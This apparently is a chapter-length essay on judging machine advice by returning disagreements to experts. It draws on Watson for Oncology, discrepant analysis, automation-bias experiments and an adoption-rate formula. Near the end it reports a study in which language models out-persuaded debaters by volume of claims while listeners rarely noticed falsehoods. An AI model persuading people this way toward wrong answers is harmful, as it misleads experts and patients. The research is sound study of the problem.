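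*The Problem of Evaluation* explains that the MYCIN team counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when both turned out to be wrong. When a machine's answer contradicts the textbook, a rater has little reason to prefer it unless the machine's evidence comes with it.

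## Return disagreements to the experts with the machine's evidence

Researchers can also show experts the machine's evidence and see whether they change their minds. The experts first commit to their own answers. Where the machine's answer differs, they then see it with its evidence, such as a marked spot on a scan or the results of a new drug trial, and keep or change their own. The adoption rate is the share of these disagreements in which the experts switch to the machine's answer.

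The case for this method is good because experts who change their minds concede that the machine's answer is better by their own standard. They have a reason to resist, since they have already recorded a different answer, and they know the subject well enough to see through many bad arguments. The method can also expose errors that all the experts made. If a machine marks a faint shadow on a scan that every radiologist overlooked, they get a chance to notice it.

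But experts also change their minds for other reasons, such as having been undecided from the start or hearing a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. If they adopt 63% of a machine's answers, the machine wasn't necessarily right 63% of the time. Studies of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, show how hard such a figure is to interpret.

### Watson and the tumour board in Bangalore

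Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center helped IBM develop Watson for Oncology. They supplied more than 1,000 training cases, their hospital's guidelines and selected medical literature. For each patient, the program sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and a doctor could click on a treatment to read the evidence for it.

In December 2016, S.P. Somashekhar of the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Center in Bangalore presented a comparison of Watson with the hospital's tumour board, a group of 12 to 15 oncologists who decide on treatments together. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers took 638 breast cancer patients whom the hospital had treated over the previous three years and obtained Watson's recommendations for them in 2016. They counted agreement when the board's treatment was in either of Watson's top two categories. Agreement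 was 79% for the 514 patients whose cancer had not spread, 46% for the 124 whose cancer had, and 73% overall.

The board then reviewed the disagreements again, and agreement rose to 90%. According to Targeted Oncology, the board changed its decision in 63% of the disagreements. This fits the other figures, since 27% of 638 patients is about 172 disagreements, and a rise of 17 percentage points is about 108 changes. (The journal version, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, gave a final agreement of 93%, as Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, notes.)

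Some of the 63% may reflect changes in cancer treatment rather than Watson's advice, because up to three years had passed since the original decisions and treatment changes quickly. A board that looked at a 2013 case in 2016 might have chosen a newer drug without Watson's help. Both news reports also mention blinding but don't explain what the board could not see. If the board didn't see Watson's recommendations, the 63% can't be the rate at which it adopted them.

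Reviewing only the disagreements would also have raised agreement even if Watson's evidence had no effect. Suppose the board firmly favours Watson's treatment for 46% of patients. For the other 54%, it wavers between Watson's treatment and an equally good one, and picks each half the time. Agreement is 46% + 27% = 73%, as in the study. If the board reconsiders only the 27% of cases in dispute, without seeing anything new, it will switch in half of them, and agreement will rise to 86.5%. If it reconsidered every case, agreement would stay at 73%, for the same reason as in the earlier GDPval example.

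So indecision alone could produce most of a rise like the one in Bangalore. How much of that rise came from indecision is unknown, because nobody asked the board to reconsider the cases where it had agreed with Watson. Somashekhar acknowledged that the study was not meant to find out whose recommendations were better.

Agreement with Watson may also depend partly on where a doctor trained. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three breast cancer specialists chose treatments without Watson's help. The one who had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering five years earlier chose one of Watson's "recommended" treatments 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the other two. The difference could be chance, but one would expect it if Watson had learned that hospital's habits along with its knowledge.

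### The 136 changed decisions

A larger study at the same hospital removed the delay. In *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, a 2019 conference abstract by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, the tumour board decided on treatment for 1,000 patients with breast, lung, colon or rectal cancer, then saw Watson's recommendations and supporting evidence. The board changed 136 decisions, citing recent evidence for a newer treatment in 55% of the changes, an alternative better suited to the patient in 30%, and new insights from genetic and clinical data in 15%.

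This is much closer to the ideal form of the method, and the 55% is its best feature. No oncologist can read every new trial, so a program can find a relevant one that a whole board has missed. The oncologists could also read the trial themselves instead of relying on Watson's recommendation. But they gave their reasons after changing their minds, and people who have deferred to a computer are unlikely to say so. A newer treatment also isn't necessarily better for the patient.

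Somashekhar and colleagues concluded that Watson had given the board a "13.6% incremental advantage". That would be right only if all 136 changes were improvements. If 100 were improvements and 36 made the treatment worse, the net gain would be 64 patients, or 6.4%, and with an even split there would be no gain. The researchers counted changes but reported no patient outcomes that could show which changes were improvements.

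The Watson study also had no control group, such as a second board that reconsidered its decisions without Watson or with a junior doctor's summary of recent trials. The original board would probably have made some of the 136 changes anyway, and others might show only that it needed someone to search the literature.

The abstract gives an overall agreement of 92% without specifying whether the researchers measured it before or after the changes. If they measured it before, there were only 80 disagreements, so at least 56 of the 136 changes must have been in cases where the board already agreed with Watson. The 92% seems more likely to be the final figure. In that case, if every change was a switch to one of Watson's treatments, agreement began at 78.4% and the board adopted Watson's advice in 136 of 216 disagreements, or 63%, the same as in the earlier study. This reconstruction is tentative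 because the agreement rates for the four cancers, weighted by number of patients, average about 90%, not the reported 92%.

IBM had ties to both studies. One author of the 1,000-case abstract had retired from IBM Research, and the journal article on the 638 cases also had authors from IBM's Watson Health division. These ties are a reason to want an independent study that measures what happened to patients, though they don't prove error.

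Much of the research on Watson measured agreement instead. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies of 2,463 patients to estimate how often the treatments Watson recommended matched those chosen by a team of doctors. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also considered the prognosis of patients with stomach cancer. Survival figures can mislead too, because doctors may depart from standard treatment for frail patients, who tend to die sooner anyway.

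In 2022, IBM sold much of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners. A product can fail commercially even if its advice is good, so the sale doesn't show whether Watson's advice was better or worse than the experts'.

### When the judges did not know which treatment was Watson's

In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (2021), Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues paired treatments that doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok had given with those Watson recommended for the same patients. The doctors had not seen Watson's advice. Of the 313 pairs, 166 were identical. A panel of the hospital's oncologists judged the other 147 without knowing which treatment came from Watson.

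| The panel's verdict on the 147 differing pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable and about equal | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the hospital's preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 |
| Only the hospital's acceptable | 47 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

Watson's treatment was better in 37 pairs and the hospital's in 61. Watson's treatment won 38% of the pairs that had a winner, well below the 63% of disagreements in which the Bangalore board changed its decision.

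The panel's notes describe some of the disputes. The panel rejected a chemotherapy recommended by Watson as too toxic for a 75-year-old with lung cancer. For another lung cancer patient, it preferred Watson's targeted drug because it considered the drug more effective than the hospital's. In a breast cancer case, it sided with Watson because the patient had a large tumour and the hospital had given no chemotherapy.

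The two results are not directly comparable, and several things besides the hidden source could explain the difference. The panel defined an acceptable treatment as one that complied with the hospital's own practices, which favoured the hospital's doctors. It also judged treatments without Watson's supporting evidence, so a well-founded but unfamiliar recommendation had little chance to win the panel over. (IBM funded the Bangkok study, which makes a result unfavourable to Watson somewhat more believable.)

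Suwanvecho and colleagues also cite a study of high-risk breast cancer in which a tumour board with access to Watson changed 5% of its decisions. The share of its decisions that followed treatment guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. Guidelines are a better test of the changes than the board's own opinion, but IBM had built national guidelines into Watson. So the board moved towards a standard that was already part of the system, and its patients benefited only if the guidelines were right for them.

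### Settling disagreements by tossing a coin

Microbiologists faced a similar problem in the 1990s. New tests could detect tiny amounts of a microbe's DNA, while older methods often involved growing the microbe in a laboratory culture. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) explains that a more sensitive new test will find infections that the old one misses. If the old test is the reference standard, these detections count as false alarms. Researchers therefore used discrepant analysis, in which they ran further tests on the disputed samples and changed the reference wherever those tests supported the new test's result.

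McAdam (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis*, shows what is wrong with this, using an invented example of 1,000 samples.

| | Reference positive | Reference negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 155 | 40 |
| New test negative | 15 | 790 |

The new test appears to have a sensitivity of 155 out of 170, or 91.2%, and a specificity of 790 out of 830, or 95.2%. If a researcher tosses a coin to settle each of the 40 cases where only the new test is positive, about 20 will be labeled infected and count as correct detections. The new test's sensitivity then rises to 175 out of 190, or 92.1%, and its specificity to 790 out of 810, or 97.5%.

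The coin contains no information about who is infected, so tossing it can't make the new test more accurate. The test's scores rise because a disputed case can only stay as it was or change in the new test's favour. The researcher never tosses a coin for the 945 cases where the tests agree, so none of them can turn into a mistake. Tossing a coin for the 15 samples that only the reference called positive would raise the new test's apparent sensitivity further, to about 96%.

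Settling disputes perfectly would not remove the bias either, as Hadgu (2000) notes in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, which argues that the new test should have no part in defining the truth. To see why, suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are infected. Both tests find 130 of them, the new test alone finds another 25, the old test alone finds another 5, and both miss 40. Neither test raises any false alarms.

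| | New test finds | Old test finds | New test's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of all 200 infected people | 155 (77.5%) | 135 (67.5%) | 10 points |
| Of the 160 known after settling every dispute correctly | 155 (96.9%) | 135 (84.4%) | 12.5 points |

The 40 people whom both tests missed count as healthy, so both tests look far too good. The new test does rank higher, as it should. The FDA guidance makes the same distinction: settling disputes with a true reference standard can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. (The difference in overall accuracy does come out correctly, at 20 people in 1,000, since it depends only on the disagreements.)

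Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, reports that some defended the method by claiming it usually gives less biased estimates of specificity than culture does, but rejects this as a general claim. It does hold in the example above. If culture were the reference, the new test's specificity would appear to be 97.1%, and settling the disputes would correct it to the true 100%. But the estimate of its sensitivity would still be 19 points too high. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) finds that the bias usually makes the test look better than it is, and that its size depends on the accuracy of all the tests involved. According to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, researchers typically advise against the method, though some have proposed modified versions.

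The FDA guidance describes repeating the old test on disputed samples as uninformative. A tumour board that reconsiders its own decisions is doing much the same thing. Its second opinion can be worth more than its first only if the board sees the machine's evidence and that evidence helps it tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Disputes that a checkable argument can settle

In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested SAFE, a system that splits a long answer into individual factual claims and checks each with a language model and Google Search. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE agreed with human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers then checked the facts themselves for a random sample of 100 disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76.

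If the annotators were right in all of the other 24, SAFE's accuracy across all the claims would be about 15 points higher than theirs (28% × (76% − 24%)). With only 100 disputes, the true figure could plausibly be from 9 to 19 points. The researchers drew the disputes at random and could check many of them, such as those about a person's date of birth, against a published source, so this is fairly strong evidence that SAFE did better than these annotators.

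The annotators were crowd workers, so the result is not evidence about professional fact-checkers. It also doesn't show how accurate SAFE is, since the researchers did not recheck the 72% of claims on which SAFE and the annotators agreed. The people who settled the disputes had also developed SAFE, and like SAFE they relied on the internet, so a falsehood that is common online could have misled both them and SAFE.

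The evidence is even better in mathematics. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems, in 2026. Suppose an answer key gives 72 and a machine gives 144. If the machine can identify the line where the problem's author divided by two twice, any competent mathematician can check that line, regardless of the author's or the machine's reputation. A wrong correction is also much less likely to survive, because the reader can look for its faulty step.

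An audit that begins from a machine's disagreements is still a form of discrepant analysis, but often a less harmful one. Suppose a machine's answers match the key on 70 of 100 problems. Auditors examine the other 30, and find that the key is wrong on ten and the machine right on eight of those. The machine's score rises to 78. This is too high only if some of the 70 matching answers are wrong. With two possible answers, any two mistakes on the same problem match. When the answer is a ten-digit number, two unrelated mistakes will almost never match. (They will if the problem has a tempting wrong answer, or if the machine has learned the key.)

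An audit can still distort a comparison with people. If a mathematician also matched the key on 70 problems and nobody re-examined their other 30 answers, the machine would appear to lead by eight points only because its disagreements with the key were reviewed. The fair procedure is to correct the key first, ideally by checking every problem, and then rescore everyone against it.

### How to correct an adoption rate

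Most professional evidence is less conclusive than a line of algebra. An oncologist who reads about a promising trial must still judge whether its patients resemble her own. In such fields, a researcher can't interpret an adoption rate without knowing how well the experts tell good advice from bad.

Suppose there are two possible answers, so that either the machine or the expert is right in each disagreement. Let r be the share of disagreements in which the machine is right. Experts adopt its answer at a rate a when it is right and at a rate b when it is wrong. The overall adoption rate A is then

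A = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Solving for r gives

r = (A − b) ÷ (a − b)

Watson's adoption rate was 0.63. If experts accept right advice 80% of the time (a = 0.8), the share of disagreements in which the machine was right depends on b, the rate at which they accept wrong advice. If b is 0.4, the machine was right in 0.23 ÷ 0.4 = 57.5% of the disagreements. If b is 0.6, it was right in 0.03 ÷ 0.2 = 15%.

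The table applies the formula to the 136 changes in the 1,000-case study, using the 216 disagreements reconstructed above. Cancer patients often have more than one reasonable treatment, so the numbers are only illustrative.

| Share of wrong advice that the board accepts (b) | Watson right in | Changes for the better | Changes for the worse | Net effect on 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71.7% of disagreements | 124 | 12 | 112 better |
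| 40% | 57.5% | 99 | 37 | 62 better |
| 60% | 15% | 26 | 110 | 84 worse |

The same 136 changes could mean that Watson greatly improved the board's decisions or made them considerably worse. The claimed advantage of 13.6% holds only if b is zero, meaning the board never accepted a wrong recommendation.

The formula also gives a benchmark. A colleague exactly as accurate as the expert will be right in half of their disagreements, so the expert should adopt the colleague's answers at a rate of (a + b) ÷ 2. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, that rate is 60%, and Watson's 63% would be barely above the benchmark for an equally accurate second board. If b is 0.6, the benchmark is 70%, and Watson would fall short of it.

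Small samples make the estimate less certain than it looks, because dividing by a − b magnifies any error in the adoption rate, A. With about 172 disagreements, as in the 638-case study, chance alone could move the adoption rate by about seven points in either direction. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, the machine's true share of right answers could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. If b is 0.6 instead, that share could be anywhere from zero to about 50%. If a and b are equal, the adoption rate contains no information about who was right.

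For the same experts, a and b vary with the task, the quality of the evidence and how it is presented. Experiments have found that people often accept wrong advice and refuse right advice. Experts will probably resist right advice most when it contradicts what they were all taught, so a may be lowest when the whole profession shares an error, which is when the disagreements matter most. A low adoption rate is therefore poor evidence that the machine was wrong.

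### A protocol for returning disagreements

A study can estimate a and b instead of guessing them, if the researchers plan for it before anyone sees the machine's answers. They should use past cases, because the design includes deliberately wrong advice that must never reach a patient under treatment. A sound version would:

1. record each expert's answer and confidence, and fix the machine's answers, before either side sees the other's;
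2. return a random sample of the disagreements, mixed with a random sample of the agreements, for which an editor supplies a plausible alternative answer;
3. add cases with a known correct answer, some with right advice that contradicts the expert and some with wrong advice;
4. present the case for both answers in the same format and at similar length, without naming the source of either;
5. replace the machine's answer with another expert's in some of the disagreements;
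6. ask for a second decision on some cases without showing any new answer or evidence;
7. have each expert decide alone, with the option of rejecting both answers, before any discussion.

The review includes cases where the machine and the experts agreed, both to find mistakes they share and to keep the experts from assuming that the machine disagreed with them on every case. Suppose they agree on 784 of 1,000 cases, and the experts abandon the agreed answer in 5 of the 100 they review again. That suggests about 39 of the 784 answers are doubtful. The FDA guidance requires a true reference standard for judging such a sample, and experts' second opinions are not one, so this estimate points to possible errors among the agreed cases but doesn't prove that there are any.

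In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, a study in Taiwan, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) rightly had three specialists review all 4,283 usable photographs, including those that an AI system had rated as harmless. But the specialists could see the system's ratings. They confirmed only 12 of the 68 lesions it had marked for urgent referral, so they were clearly willing to overrule it. They found four urgent lesions it had missed, so its measured sensitivity was 12 out of 16, or 75%. If seeing its ratings led them to overlook another four, the true figure would be 60%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the review was unblinded and call for further studies with blinded assessment.

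Hiding the source of each answer is harder when experts review their own cases, because they will recognise the answer they gave. Researchers can send half of the disputes to experts who have not seen them before. If these new experts choose the machine's answer much more often than the original experts do, pride is probably keeping the original experts from changing their answers.

The experts' answers also need a proper defence, so that the machine's answer has to beat a serious argument to win. In Bangalore, Watson's recommendations came with published evidence, while the board had only its memory of why it had chosen something else. Any answer may look stronger if it is the only one with references. One remedy is to have the same writer or language model make the best case for each answer, and have an expert who holds the opposing view correct each case.

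Planted wrong advice gives an estimate of b only if it is as convincing as the machine's real mistakes. Suppose experts accept 50% of the machine's own errors but only 20% of the planted ones, because the planted ones are cruder. With A at 0.63 and a at 0.8, the researchers would conclude that the machine was right in 72% of the disagreements, when the true figure was 43%. The best wrong advice to plant is therefore the machine's own past mistakes, with the evidence it gave for them, from cases where a later outcome revealed the truth. The right advice can come from cases where an outcome proved the machine right and the experts wrong.

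Other experts' answers provide a check that doesn't require knowing a and b. Suppose experts review the machine's answers and their colleagues' answers in the same format, with the source hidden. If they adopt 63% of the machine's answers and 50% of their colleagues', the machine has probably done better than a typical colleague. If they adopt 63% of both, the result doesn't show that the machine is better. This comparison assumes that experts judge arguments for both kinds of answer equally well. Fluent writing can undermine that assumption, which is another reason to have one writer prepare all the arguments.

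The cases that experts reconsider without any new information show how often they change their minds unprompted. If they switch to the machine's answer in 20% of disagreements without seeing it, and in 63% after seeing its evidence, then a good deal of the 63% is ordinary indecision. If the Bangalore researchers had asked the board to reconsider even 50 of its 172 disputed cases without new information, they would have had some idea of how much of the rise from 73% to 90% was due to Watson.

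## How often experts accept wrong advice and refuse right advice

To correct an adoption rate, a researcher needs to know a, the share of a machine's right answers that experts adopt, and b, the share of its wrong answers that they adopt. Experiments on cases with known answers can measure both.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 doctors looked for cancer and precancerous changes in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, an abnormal lining of the gullet. Each doctor judged 48 videos unaided, then again with an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas. Pathologists had confirmed every diagnosis from tissue samples.

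The paper reports that doctors disregarded correct AI suggestions in 16% of cases. This figure is low partly because it covers all 1,034 judgements, and in most of them the doctor and the AI had agreed from the start. Readers can count the disagreements alone using the paper's full table.

| | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 70 of 183 (38%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
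| Experts | 16 of 57 (28%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| All | 86 of 240 (36%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

When the AI disagreed with the doctors and was right, they refused its advice 64% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 74% with its help, but the AI alone was right on 85% of the videos.

The experts adopted right and wrong advice at the same rate. A researcher who knew only that they had adopted 28% of the AI's answers could have concluded nothing about the AI, which was in fact right in 57 of its 75 disagreements with them. The estimate is rough, because the experts received wrong advice in only 18 disagreements, and the true gap between the two rates could easily be 20 points in either direction. Even the non-experts' gap of nine points could be chance. (The paper counts four experts, but the table's 282 expert judgements, at 48 each, would take about six.)

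Roser and colleagues also report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer when the AI was also right (p = 0.042). The published counts reproduce that p-value if one compares only the answers that doctors changed after correct advice. Experts abandoned a correct answer in 5 of their 21 changes, and non-experts in 6 of their 76. The rates are 2.7% for experts and 1.3% for non-experts across all cases in which the doctor and the AI were both right at first, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper attributes these changes to distrust of algorithms, but a second look at a difficult video seems just as likely a cause, since the AI had agreed with the doctor's first answer.

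The doctors also rated their confidence from 0 to 9. It rose by 0.8 points on average when they corrected a mistake and by 1.0 when they introduced one, though the second figure comes from only 31 changes. Confidence after a change is therefore a doubtful guide to whether the change was right. In interviews, doctors often could not say why they had ignored the AI, except that it "did not feel right."

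### Ten more datasets

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same reluctance in ten earlier datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements. Some came from dermatologists and endoscopists, others from lay people who judged deepfake videos, hotel reviews or the chance that an offender would be rearrested. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

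At rates like these, the adoption rate can't exceed 34%, even for a machine that is always right. Watson's 63% is far above that, so the Bangalore board either took advice much more readily than these people did or changed its mind for other reasons.

The gap of only 14 points between a and b also makes it hard to infer how often a machine is right from how often people adopt its answers. If a machine is right in half of its disagreements with people, they will adopt its answer in 27% of them. If it is right in 60%, they will adopt its answer in 28.4%. A researcher who knew a and b exactly would still need about 8,000 disagreements to have an 80% chance of telling these two machines apart. If the researcher had the true answers to the disputed cases, about 200 would be enough.

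Berger and colleagues also considered settling disputes by having a second person judge the case without seeing the AI's answer or the first person's. They simulated this by pairing people who had judged the same case unaided.

| When the AI and the first person disagree | First person switches to the AI's answer | Second person gives the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong | 20% | 53% |

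The second person sided with the AI far more often than the first, whether the AI was right or wrong. The second person accepted the AI's answer 18 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 14 points for the first person. So the second person was not much better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but had no earlier answer to defend. This supports sending some disputes to experts who have not seen them before. It also shows how much human and AI mistakes can overlap, because when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person made the AI's mistake more than half the time.

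### Two errors in using a machine's probabilities

An expert can also move only partway towards a machine's answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured this with 227 professional radiologists and 324 patients' chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, or with the X-ray plus the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities, or both. The AI was the *CheXpert* model, which uses only the image. Before starting, the radiologists learned how it had performed against other radiologists and saw 50 examples of its output.

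Five chest specialists set the reference answers, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel. The panel had the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its probabilities moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. Their average accuracy didn't improve, because they did better when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent but worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%, so they could make good use of familiar kinds of new information.

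To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources. It works with odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

log(final odds) = w₁ × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + w₂ × log(odds from own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how much more likely its output would be if the patient had the disease than if not. If that evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the radiologist should give each a weight of 1. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the AI's output is nine times as likely in a patient who has it as in one who doesn't. Combining the two correctly gives 69%, but a radiologist using the estimated weights would arrive at 34%.

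Besides giving the AI too little weight, the radiologists treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a shadow and estimates a 50% chance of disease, while the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the radiologist takes it as further evidence of disease and, with the estimated weights, goes up to 59%. But the AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, so it is no reason to go up and may be a reason to come down. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while correct reasoning would have lowered them.

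Agarwal and colleagues found similar results when they kept only the cases on which the panel reached a clear decision. Doubtful reference answers therefore probably don't explain the two errors, although this check can't rule out a mistake shared by the whole panel.

The first error makes experts less likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. The second is more troubling when experts in a field share a mistake. If training on radiologists' labels has led an AI system to miss faint shadows, its reading will match that of a radiologist who misses one. A radiologist who takes that match for an independent second opinion will become more confident in the mistake.

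### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The doctors in the Barrett's study mostly kept their first answers, but radiologists who see the advice before they answer can behave very differently. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In their study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

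| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers did 37 points worse with wrong suggestions. These figures are not estimates of b, though, because nobody recorded what the readers would have said without the suggestions, so a reader who would have made the same mistake alone appears to have been misled. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, has the same weakness because it counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias.

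Timing may explain much of the contrast with the Barrett's doctors, who had already given their answers when they saw the advice. If so, asking experts to answer first protects them from wrong advice but also makes them refuse right advice. But the ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made Dratsch's readers unusually trusting.

Wrong advice can also affect where experts look. In a mammography experiment reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI wrongly gave the all-clear for some cancers. The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. If an all-clear discourages radiologists from examining a spot, they are less able to correct the AI's mistake.

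Experience sometimes gives much better protection against wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. Where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The study had too few readers and scans to rule out a moderate effect on experts.

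Language models add a further difficulty, because they can write a fluent case for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) set out to test whether training in the use of AI protects doctors from this. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians worked through six cases and were free to consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. One group's suggestions were free of errors, and the other group's contained planted errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. (The newsletter calls this a 14-point reduction, though the two averages differ by 11.6. The larger figure may include a statistical adjustment.)

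If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the physicians scored about 23 points lower on those cases. Some of that difference would come from lacking good advice rather than from receiving bad advice, since the comparison group had correct suggestions for the same cases. A third group without any AI would have separated the two effects.

### Whether explanations help experts tell right from wrong

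An explanation helps only if it raises a more than b. Berger and colleagues measured this by separating the ability to tell right advice from wrong from a general willingness to accept advice. The ability is

d′ = z(a) − z(b)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is zero for people who adopt right and wrong advice equally often. A value of 1 would mean, for example, adopting 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong. The average rates in the ten datasets, 34% and 20%, give about 0.4. By the same formula, the non-experts in the Barrett's study had a d′ of about 0.3 and the experts almost exactly zero.

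Four of the ten datasets included versions in which the AI explained its answers, which added more than 50,000 judgements. Overall, the explanations did not clearly change people's ability to tell right advice from wrong or their willingness to accept advice. Dermatologists who received explanations with the AI's diagnoses of skin lesions were no more accurate than those who received the diagnoses alone.

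Most of these explanations highlighted the words or parts of an image that had influenced the AI, or showed similar examples. They can show what the AI responded to without showing whether it was right to do so. If the AI cites a clinical trial instead, an oncologist can look the trial up. The datasets don't cover that kind of evidence, so it is still unknown whether citations help experts more than heatmaps do.

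In a news item from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Agarwal's study was a rough test of the first suggestion. Its radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, and their judgements got worse when those probabilities were uncertain. Still, an AI's uncertainty can be informative. In the Barrett's study, the AI's highlighting was steady in 82% of the changes that corrected a mistake but in only 38% of those that introduced one. Experts might learn to use such a signal with practice and feedback, which neither study gave them.

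A researcher can also ask experts why they switched. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents who changed a rating gave three kinds of reason about equally often: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than themselves, or the reason was something else or unclear. Only the first kind is a judgement on the evidence. When residents kept their rating and changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. People can't always report accurately why they changed their minds, but one extra question would let a study distinguish these reasons instead of counting them all as adoption.

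### When the machine is the better debater

An AI system that argues well could lead experts to accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had current language models and people try to change the minds of members of the British public about policy questions such as immigration and health in online text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, on a scale of 0 to 100.

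The models' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

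Suppose that fluent argument persuades half of the people who would otherwise have refused a machine's answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. If we start from the rates in the ten datasets, the adoption rate would change as follows.

| | Plain advice | Persuasive advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted (a) | 34% | 67% |
| Wrong advice adopted (b) | 20% | 60% |
| Adoption rate of a machine that is right in half of disagreements | 27% | 63.5% |
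| Disagreements needed to tell it from a machine that is right in 60% | about 8,000 | about 37,000 |

The machine is no more accurate in the second column than in the first, but its adoption rate is now about the same as Watson's. A high adoption rate is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy when a machine argues well, unless the study also measures how often experts accept its wrong answers.

Hackenburg's experiment measured how AI models changed lay people's opinions on policy questions. Most such questions have no answer key, so it did not measure whether people adopted wrong answers. It also did not test experts, so it does not show that they would accept wrong advice. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, which a hospital would not normally do.

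An oncologist checking whether a trial enrolled patients like her own is in a very different position from someone hearing a string of claims about immigration. She knows what a good trial looks like and can read this one herself, so she will notice a false description of it. Some of the evidence supports this view. The most experienced aneurysm readers ignored the AI's false alarms, and Dratsch's most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others. In Hackenburg's data, the models' advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0).

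But the reply holds only if the expert checks. Nobody can look up 37 claims in the time a tumour board spends on one patient, and an accurate quotation from a real trial can still support the wrong treatment if the machine leaves out a second trial that found the opposite. The Barrett's experts could check by watching the videos again, but they still adopted wrong advice as often as right advice. Expertise probably helps most when the evidence is short, specific and decisive, like a line in a proof.

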